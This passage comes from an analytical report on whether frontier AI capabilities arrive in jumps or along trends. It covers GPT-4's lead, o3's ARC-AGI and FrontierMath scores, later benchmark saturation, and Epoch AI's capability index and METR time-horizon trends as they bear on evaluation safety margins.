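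The size of the leap depends heavily on the comparison. Epoch AI extended its capabilities index (ECI) back to late 2021 and also collected METR's time horizons. The table applies AI Impacts' "years early" formula to both.

| GPT-4 compared with | Rise | Past rate used | Years early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022), ECI | 7.2 points | 8.3 points a year | About 0 |
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023), ECI | 16.8 points | 8.3 points a year | About 2 |
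| GPT-3.5, time horizon | Ninefold | Doubling every 11 months | About 1.8 |

Meta's LLaMA-65B was the best earlier model in the standard index, which leaves out everything before 2023. It was a poor guide to the frontier, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored almost ten points higher. The first row is therefore the fairer comparison on the ECI, and it shows a year's worth of progress in a year. However, that rate, 8.3 points a year, comes from a line fitted partly to GPT-4 itself. The earlier record-holders in the data all date from a period of just over three months, too short to establish a separate trend.

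The third row avoids that circularity by using only earlier models, but it has just two, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its rate comes from a single interval and is as weak as the one for AlexNet. It also uses a later version, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, in place of the original GPT-3.5.

Measurement error is large too. The ECI's 90% interval runs from 115 to 133 for GPT-4 and from 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's updated GPT-4 of June 2023 scores four points below the March version, which is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These data are too imprecise to show whether a model arrived on schedule or a year or two early.

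Over a longer period, GPT-4's gain looks typical. Epoch AI found that time horizons rose 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so they doubled every six months or slightly longer in both cases.

### The year after GPT-4

The flat stretch after GPT-4 is easier to see. In the September 2026 version of its index, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2. No model beat that until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 in February 2024, after GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median among the 17 leaders after GPT-4 was about seven weeks, according to an analysis that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July.

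The exact length of GPT-4's lead is less meaningful than it seems, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader, and a gap of 0.3 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. GPT-4's lead also may not be the longest. In the extended data, no model beats GPT-3.5 between March 2022 and GPT-4's release 364 days later. Epoch AI thinks a comparably long lead before 2023 is unlikely, but the scores from that period are too uncertain to be sure.

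Time horizons also grew slowly in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 5.4 minutes, and Claude 3 Opus on tasks of about 6.4 minutes. Had the horizon kept doubling every six and a half months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by Claude 3 Opus's release. A GPT-4 Turbo model reached 8.6 minutes in November 2023, though the uncertainty ranges of all three models overlap widely.

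A developer who estimated the trend rate r from the best ECI scores during that year would have found about 0.3 points a year. The best score then rose ten points in less than seven months, with the arrival of the first reasoning models in September 2024. A flat year is therefore a poor reason to set a safety margin that assumes another flat year. If GPT-4 was on trend, a margin of r × T_test would have covered its release, as long as r came from several years of data. If it was two years early, the margin would also have needed room for a jump J of about 17 ECI points.

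## Reasoning models on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced a much stronger one, o3, on 20 December. The scores it reported for o3 on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath are among the best-known examples of an apparent jump in a language model's ability. Some of these scores were lower in later testing, and by late 2026 newer models could solve nearly all of both tests.

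### How the tests work

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with problems unlike those it has seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In one puzzle from the public training set, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and in the second, every black area enclosed by the lines has turned yellow. Most people work out this rule quickly.

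ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, publishes some of the puzzles and holds others back. Its main results for commercial models come from a "semi-private" set of 100 puzzles.

FrontierMath is a benchmark from Epoch AI made up of new problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check and that are very hard to guess. Many of the problems might take human specialists hours or days, according to Our World in Data. A model submits its answer as Python code and can run Python while it works. It gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing for partial progress. Tiers 1 to 3 originally contained 300 problems, and Tier 4 had another 50 exceptionally difficult ones.

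Both tests therefore reward only complete success, so steady improvement can look like a sudden rise, as it did with GPT-3's addition.

### What OpenAI announced in December 2024

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results of ARC Prize's own tests of o3. The model solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model without reasoning training, had solved 5%, and GPT-3 had solved none in 2020. ARC Prize called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

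On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported 25.2%, against a previous best of about 2%.

Comparing o3 with GPT-4o makes the ARC result look more abrupt than it was. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that the o1 models had already reached 32%, and that a system researcher Jeremy Berman built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 53%. Years earlier, programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had solved up to half the puzzles. A large combination of entries to ARC Prize's contest, using little computation, scored 81% on a different hidden set. Machines could already solve many of these puzzles, so the surprise was that a general-purpose language model could solve them too.

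### What shrank the jump

ARC Prize later estimated that o3's 75.7% run cost about $26 a puzzle and its 87.5% run about $4,560. People had solved the puzzles for roughly $5 each. In the cheaper run, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle. In the more expensive run, it made 1,024 attempts and generated an average of 57 million tokens per puzzle.

OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, and the semi-private puzzles were different, but this still weakens the comparison with models that had not been trained on the format. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training to test, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

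The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one it had announced. According to OpenAI, the released model was smaller, tuned for use in products such as ChatGPT, and not trained on ARC puzzles. At its medium setting, it solved about 53% of the semi-private set, compared with 75.7% for the announced model. Because the two differed in size, tuning, training on ARC puzzles and computation, the gap between their scores does not show how much any one of these factors mattered.

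OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions, which many people learned only around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI and OpenAI had agreed orally that OpenAI would not train on this material. Even if OpenAI kept to that agreement, its access could have affected its score, for instance if it chose settings that happened to suit those problems.

The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI's 25.2% came from a different model and an older, smaller selection of problems, and OpenAI had probably allowed more computation and used better scaffolding. The lower score therefore does not show that the 25.2% was false or that problems had leaked into training.

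The higher scores may be more relevant to safety margins, because they came from a model that OpenAI had in-house four months before it released a weaker version to customers. Anyone who tracked only released models would have dated the advance too late and underestimated it.

### Measuring the jumps in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these gains, because a point is worth more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Log-odds partly correct for this. For a score s, written as a fraction:

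log-odds = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

If scores follow the simplest kind of S-shaped curve as ability grows, their log-odds rise in a straight line. A score of 2% has log-odds of ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.9, and 25.2% has log-odds of ln(0.252 ÷ 0.748) = −1.1, so the gain is 2.8 units. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

| Comparison | Scores | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
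| FrontierMath, previous best to announced o3 | 2% to 25.2% | 23 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath, previous best to released o3 | 2% to 10% | 8 | 1.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4o to announced o3 | 5% to 75.7% | 71 | 4.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4o to o1 | 5% to 32% | 27 | 2.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1, o1 to announced o3 | 32% to 75.7% | 44 | 1.9 |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3 with 172 times the computation | 75.7% to 87.5% | 12 | 0.8 |

(ARC-AGI-1 is the original test, which ARC Prize renamed when it introduced a successor.)

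The ARC-AGI gain is three times as large as the FrontierMath gain in percentage points, but only about one and a half times as large in log-odds. Epoch AI's retest reduces the FrontierMath gain by about two thirds in percentage points, but by only 40% in log-odds.

The ARC gain also came in two steps, and o1's was slightly larger. In percentage points, o3's step looks much bigger because it crossed the middle of the scale, where scores rise fastest.

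More computation alone probably does not explain the step from o1 to o3. Multiplying o3's computation by 172 added 0.8 units, or about 0.36 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the step of 1.9 units from o1 to o3 would take more than 100,000 times as much computation. This estimate is crude, because the first few extra attempts probably help more than the thousandth. But it fits ARC Prize's judgement that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced these results.

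The "years early" formula requires a past rate of progress, but GPT-3 scored zero, which is infinitely low in log-odds, so the calculation has to assume a higher score. If GPT-3 would really have solved one puzzle in 1,000, progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4o was about one log-odds unit a year, and the announced o3 came roughly three and a half years early. If GPT-3 would have solved one in 200, past progress was slower and the announced o3 came more than six years early. Under the same two assumptions, the released o3 came roughly two and four years early, respectively. All of these are large jumps by the standards of AI, but the estimates rest on a guess about GPT-3 and on a single interval of past progress. They also ignore Berman's system, which was only one unit behind the announced o3.

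No such estimate is possible for FrontierMath, which was only weeks old when OpenAI announced its score. The measured gain is also sensitive to small errors in the starting score. On a test of 300 problems, 1% and 2% differ by three correct answers, but if the true starting score were 1% rather than 2%, the gain would be 3.5 units instead of 2.8.

### ARC-AGI-2 and a steadier climb

ARC Prize had already begun work on a harder version of the puzzles. It expected o3 to score perhaps under 30% on them even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would get over 95% without training. The released o3 scored 3%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

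ARC-AGI-2 scores alone showed no jump in the spring of 2025. The puzzles had the same format as those in the original ARC-AGI, and people still found them easy, but the test started at a higher level of difficulty.

The score then rose for a year and a half. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% in December 2025, at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's results for 2025. GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% in April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

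| Date | Model | Score | Gain in log-odds | Gain per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The total gain is 6.6 units, more than the announced o3 gained over GPT-4o on the first test, but it was spread over many releases. By April 2026, the website There's An AI For That listed results for 17 models, with a median of 45.1% and scores spread across the whole scale. Scores rose at a fairly even pace until they got close to the top.

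The ceiling is easiest to see on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize lists ten entries between June and November 2026 that all scored exactly 98.5%.

Much smaller systems made a similar climb. In ARC Prize's annual contest, where programs must run offline, the best score on a private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, close to Opus 4.5's score on the semi-private set a year before. The small model is not a general assistant. A high ARC score does not show whether a system has broad reasoning ability or only a narrow skill at grid puzzles.

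### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of test setup

In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a quite different test made up of small games with no stated rules or goal. At each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, and it has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what its moves do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on how many actions the model needs at each level compared with people who are also playing for the first time, so it isn't just the share of games won.

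Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The table shows the best results over time on the standard setup, which gives all models the same minimal software.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6 | 1.7 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22 | 1.6 |
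| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 33 | 1.4 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 19 | 0.9 |

Progress measured in points seems to rise sharply in the summer and then slow down, but each new record added about one to two units in log-odds. The conversion to log-odds is rougher here than for the other tests because the score measures efficiency as well as success. GPT-6.2 Astra, which also came out in November, reached 70.3% on this setup.

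ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model as a "noticeable step-function change" in capability. On the standard setup, its score was close to what the earlier trend predicted. From March to Opus 5's result in late July, the record had risen by roughly 1.1 log-odds units a month. At that rate it would have risen about another 1.5 units by early September, and GPT-6 Astra raised it by 1.4. The trend covered only four months and was very steep, so matching it still meant going from 30% to 63% in six weeks. Chollet had guessed that models would need about a year to exhaust the test.

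The higher figure, 99.9%, came from a second setup. OpenAI had complained that the standard software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the reasoning was kept and the old history was summarised. ARC Prize replied that it used one setup for everyone to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. From September, ARC Prize reported results from both setups.

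GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, where its run also cost less (about $19,000 instead of $26,000). The change in software raised its score by 6.4 units in log-odds, nearly as much as all the progress on ARC-AGI-2 in a year and a half. Part of that gain is an artefact, because log-odds rise without limit as a score nears 100%. (GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup, which is infinite in log-odds.) But other models also did better on the adapted setup, though by a smaller margin. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on the adapted one.

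The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores come from different setups, so the gap also reflects better software. On the standard setup alone, the gain between the two models was 3.0 units instead of 9.4.

Other scaffolding raised the older model's score even more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's test on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. With the new software it scored 95.4%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). OpenAI had not changed the model. A developer that relied on the score without this software would have badly underestimated what the model could do, and someone outside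 the company could have unlocked the missing ability at any time. This gap is a very large E in the condition for a safety margin.

The standard setup is still useful for ranking models, so ARC Prize keeps it. A safety test should instead use the strongest setup that a determined user could build.

### FrontierMath since o3

FrontierMath's later scores are harder to compare with earlier ones because the test changed. In 2026 Epoch AI audited the problems and found errors in 42% of them (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 (Digital Applied, 2026). Scores rose and the ranking of models stayed much the same, which suggests that the old version had marked some correct answers wrong. The o3 scores come from the old version, so they may be somewhat low, although the errors would have affected earlier models too.

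On the corrected test, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares the Tier 4 score with that of Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the same company, which was below 10% at the start of the year. Going from 10% to 88% is a gain of 4.2 log-odds units, about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and the announced o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Some of the gain is probably due to the audit. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, between the other two models, so not all of the rise came at once.

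By September, OpenAI reported these scores on the corrected Tier 4:

| Model | Tier 4 score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is 1.7 log-odds units, as large as the increase from the old 2% record to the released o3's score. But Tier 4 has at most 50 problems, so the lead amounts to only four or five of them, and the next model has very little room to improve. The benchmark became nearly useless for comparing the best models less than two years after they were scoring 2% on it.

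### A new ability, or a test in the steep part of the curve?

These results may mean that reasoning training gave models an ability they had lacked, or that ability grew steadily and the tests happened to be at a difficulty where small gains in ability raise scores sharply.

The second explanation is persuasive, partly because benchmark builders choose problems that current models fail, then build a harder test once models solve them. ARC Prize says its tests must advance along with the models. Scores on every test in such a series start near zero, and if models keep improving at all, they will eventually rise steeply. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual. Its speed is better evidence, and so is a rise that remains steep after scores are converted to log-odds.

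By that standard, ARC-AGI-1 is the strongest case for a real break. Four years of scaling raised language models' scores from 0% to 5%, and two generations of reasoning models then added about four units in seven months. An S-shaped curve can hide slow progress near the bottom, but if models had already been improving at the later rate of seven units a year, GPT-3 would have solved fewer than one puzzle in ten billion, which is implausibly low. Reasoning models also made gains on FrontierMath, where the problems have little in common with ARC-AGI-1's coloured grids.

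According to Chollet of ARC Prize, older models mostly retrieved and applied patterns they had learned, while the new ones could combine those patterns at test time by writing out and comparing many possible lines of reasoning. ARC Prize admitted that it was speculating about the details of how o3 worked.

It was also more cautious a year later. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that the reasoning of leading models was still limited to areas their training had covered, and that this was creating new forms of contamination. Ordinary contamination means test questions have leaked into the training data. In the new forms, a company could train on so many similar puzzles that the hidden set is no longer unfamiliar, even if it has never seen any of the hidden puzzles.

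Practice does not fully explain GPT-6 Astra's results. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more trial and error than people even after they learned to win. The model kept compact notes on each game in a kind of shorthand algebra it invented as it went. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model looked impressive and others' reports suggested a genuine advance, but that the key unknown was how robust the ability was.

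There is also evidence of mathematical ability from outside the benchmark. Infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within some fixed distance of each other, and for more than a decade the smallest proven distance was 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The answer to an open problem can't leak into training data, and nobody chose this problem for a difficulty at which scores rise quickly. The result confirms that the mathematical ability is real, but it doesn't show when the ability arrived or whether it came in a jump.

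The most plausible account combines both explanations. Reasoning training produced a real improvement around the end of 2024, large on ARC-AGI-1 and smaller on FrontierMath once Epoch AI had tested the released model. The scoring then made it look more sudden than it was. Later progress on these tests was extremely fast, but it came in many steps, and no later release on the standard setups stood out from the others as clearly as o1 and o3 had from GPT-4o. That looks more like a change in slope than a single level shift. Neither benchmark family can confirm a change in slope, because models went from very low scores to high ones on each test within about two years. Measuring a longer trend requires pooling many tests, as Epoch AI's combined mathematics index does.

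## A jump or a faster trend? Pooled measures of progress since 2023

Two pooled measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, cover a long enough period to help distinguish a one-off step from a lasting change of pace. METR bases its time horizon on tasks that take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024. On the ECI, the change was a fairly small step followed by a much steeper trend.

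### How the two scales work

The ECI uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. For a model m and a benchmark b, the central equation is

log-odds of m's score on b = a_b × (C_m − D_b)

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 scores 12% and one with a capability of 160 scores 88%. If the slope were 0.4, the same two models would score 2% and 98%.

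A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models tested on some of each one's benchmarks. The equation doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between them.

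METR's equation is nearly the same, with human working time in place of estimated difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure after finding that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model can do it. METR pays specialists to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits

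log-odds of success = α − β × log2(t)

where t is the human time in minutes. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β. A model has an even chance when the log-odds are zero, so its 50% time horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). With α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would succeed on 88% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute ones.

These are averages over many tasks. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed on every attempt at another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

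### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third was a single line that could bend, with the fit determining whether and when. The other five accelerated smoothly. The most extreme of these was a hyperbola, a type of curve that also fitted the growth of Royal Navy warships until they stopped growing.

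A curve with more adjustable parts can fit past data better without forecasting any better. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions against later models, then added one more data point and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. It also repeated the analysis with the data prepared in different ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

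On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real break.

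The three measures that sped up are not fully independent, because all rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Another weakness is that the researchers devised the separate-lines curve after they knew how well reasoning models had done, and testing it on later data only partly corrects for this hindsight.

Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Forecasts depend on which shape is right, because separate lines imply that the new pace will hold steady, while a smooth curve implies that it will keep rising and that any value of r (the trend rate in the condition for a safety margin) will soon be too low.

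### A step worth about nine months

Epoch AI updated its trend lines for the ECI in September 2026, using every model that set a record for its type. The best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models. Epoch AI did not convert the step between the lines into months, but this can be calculated from its published values.

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6. The other line rises by 6.4 points a year, calculated from unrounded values.

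137.3 − 132.6 = 4.7 points

4.7 ÷ 6.4 = 0.73 years, or about nine months

The change in slope soon mattered more than the step. The reasoning line rises 7.8 points a year faster than the older one, so after seven months the steeper slope had added as much as the step had. By September 2026 the reasoning line was about 20 points above where the older line would have been, and the step accounted for less than a quarter of the difference.

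In the example from the start of the report, a developer needed eight months to test a model and respond. In that time, ordinary progress would use up 4.3 ECI points of its safety margin at the old pace and 9.5 at the new pace. The faster trend therefore uses up an extra 5.2 points in every eight-month window, whereas the step used up 4.7 points once.

The first reasoning models appeared to fit the old trend. o1-mini scored 136.6, just under the 137.7 upper limit of the 90% band around that trend. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, which was above the band's upper limit of 139.2 at that point and about 16 months ahead of the trend.

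The size of the step depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's older trend line includes non-reasoning models released after o1-mini, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. AI Impacts' "years early" formula uses only earlier record-holders, which gained just 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Measured that way, o1-mini was about two years early. That baseline includes the flat year after GPT-4, so it probably makes the step look too large.

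A comparison that uses no rate gives a smaller estimate. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6, slightly more than o1-mini had scored five and a half months earlier. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, but the result suggests that o1-mini was only months ahead of non-reasoning models. No model that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning ever matched o1.

### Progress sped up before reasoning models arrived

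The average of 6.4 points a year includes the flat year after GPT-4. Over the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. The reasoning line's 14 points a year is only about a quarter faster than that.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the break on the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and found that the pace had risen from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Both dates are approximate because each depends on only a few record-setting models.

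Reasoning training is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more reinforcement learning and spent more computation on each answer. If much of the gain came from expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, progress should slow once that training takes up a large share of a company's computation. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon had shown such a slowdown by November 2026.

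### Claude Fable 5.2 at the edge of the band

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had released the model two days earlier. The September trend line, extended to that date, reaches 167.9.

(174 − 167.9) ÷ 14.2 = 0.43 years, or about five months

The score is almost exactly at the top of the 90% band, which was 173.9. About one new record in twenty should land above the band by chance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached roughly the same level a few days later, so a fluke in testing one model is a less likely explanation, though the same quirk in the benchmarks could have raised both scores.

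The comparison also assumes that the scale didn't change between September and November. Epoch AI's trend uses scores from 1 September, and adding new results can change the estimates for older models and benchmarks. Fixing two models at 130 and 150 keeps the middle of the scale stable, but Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 24 points above the higher of these. If recalculation had stretched the top of the scale by two points, Fable 5.2 would be comfortably inside the band. Its score is better read as a sign that the trend may be steepening than as a second jump.

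### METR's doubling times

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter, for several reasons.

| Published | Task set | Models covered | Doubling time | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
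| January 2026 | Enlarged | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| January 2026 | Enlarged | Since 2024 | 89 days | |
| November 2026 | Enlarged again | Recent models | About 3.6 months (110 days) | |

The January figures come from METR (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Much of the difference between 165 and 131 days comes from this change. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore rose from about 25-fold to 61-fold.

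In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That is almost twice as fast as the original estimate but slower than the 89-day doubling time in the January update. The tasks and models differ between rows, so the table does not show a steady acceleration.

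Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend, especially near the top of the task set. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures to show where its limit was. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few professionals could take a month off to do it. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that were meant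 to take eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The check could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well.

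### Do the units mean anything?

Neither scale has a natural unit. A rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160, because the spacing depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while leaving the ranking of models almost unchanged. Whether progress is "twice as fast" therefore depends partly on how the scale is spaced. The nine-month step is less affected, because stretching that part of the scale would stretch both the step and the old trend.

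Minutes of human work are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, whereas METR assumes it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. It is therefore much easier for a model's horizon to rise from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

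Two facts count against this flat region as the explanation for the acceleration, even though the models of 2023 and 2024 were crossing it. First, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore appears to track ability well, even where its minutes are not literally right. Second, horizons kept growing quickly after models had left the flat region. They rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 113 days.

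Some critics suspect that both measures are distorted in the same way. Many benchmarks built after 2024 test multi-step reasoning, mathematics and coding, which reasoning models are good at, and they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did. METR's longer tasks also differ in kind from its shortest ones, which are single small actions. Steady progress could therefore appear to speed up as models moved from one kind of test to the other. WeirdML, a single test throughout, showed no acceleration, which fits this theory and Epoch AI's equally well. The continued fast growth among METR's longer tasks is harder to explain this way, because models had already made the switch.

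### Could the curve be about to flatten?

Exponential growth and the early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, look almost the same. On the simplest sigmoid, the growth rate at horizon h is

k × (1 − h ÷ K)

where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When the horizon has reached a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth, so a doubling time of 3.6 months has become 4.0. With intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, nobody could see that difference on METR's chart. The statistician's version of the complaint, which Jonas Moss put in the title of a February 2026 essay, is that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories.

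METR rejects a sigmoid because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason supports the critics as much as METR, because it means the data can't rule out a ceiling either. The dispute matters a great deal for forecasts of 2028 but little for a safety margin that has to last eight months, because the two curves give similar predictions over that period unless the ceiling is already close.

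### Faster at work that a computer can check

A more serious objection is that the faster trend may apply only to some kinds of work. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often do that easily. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check.

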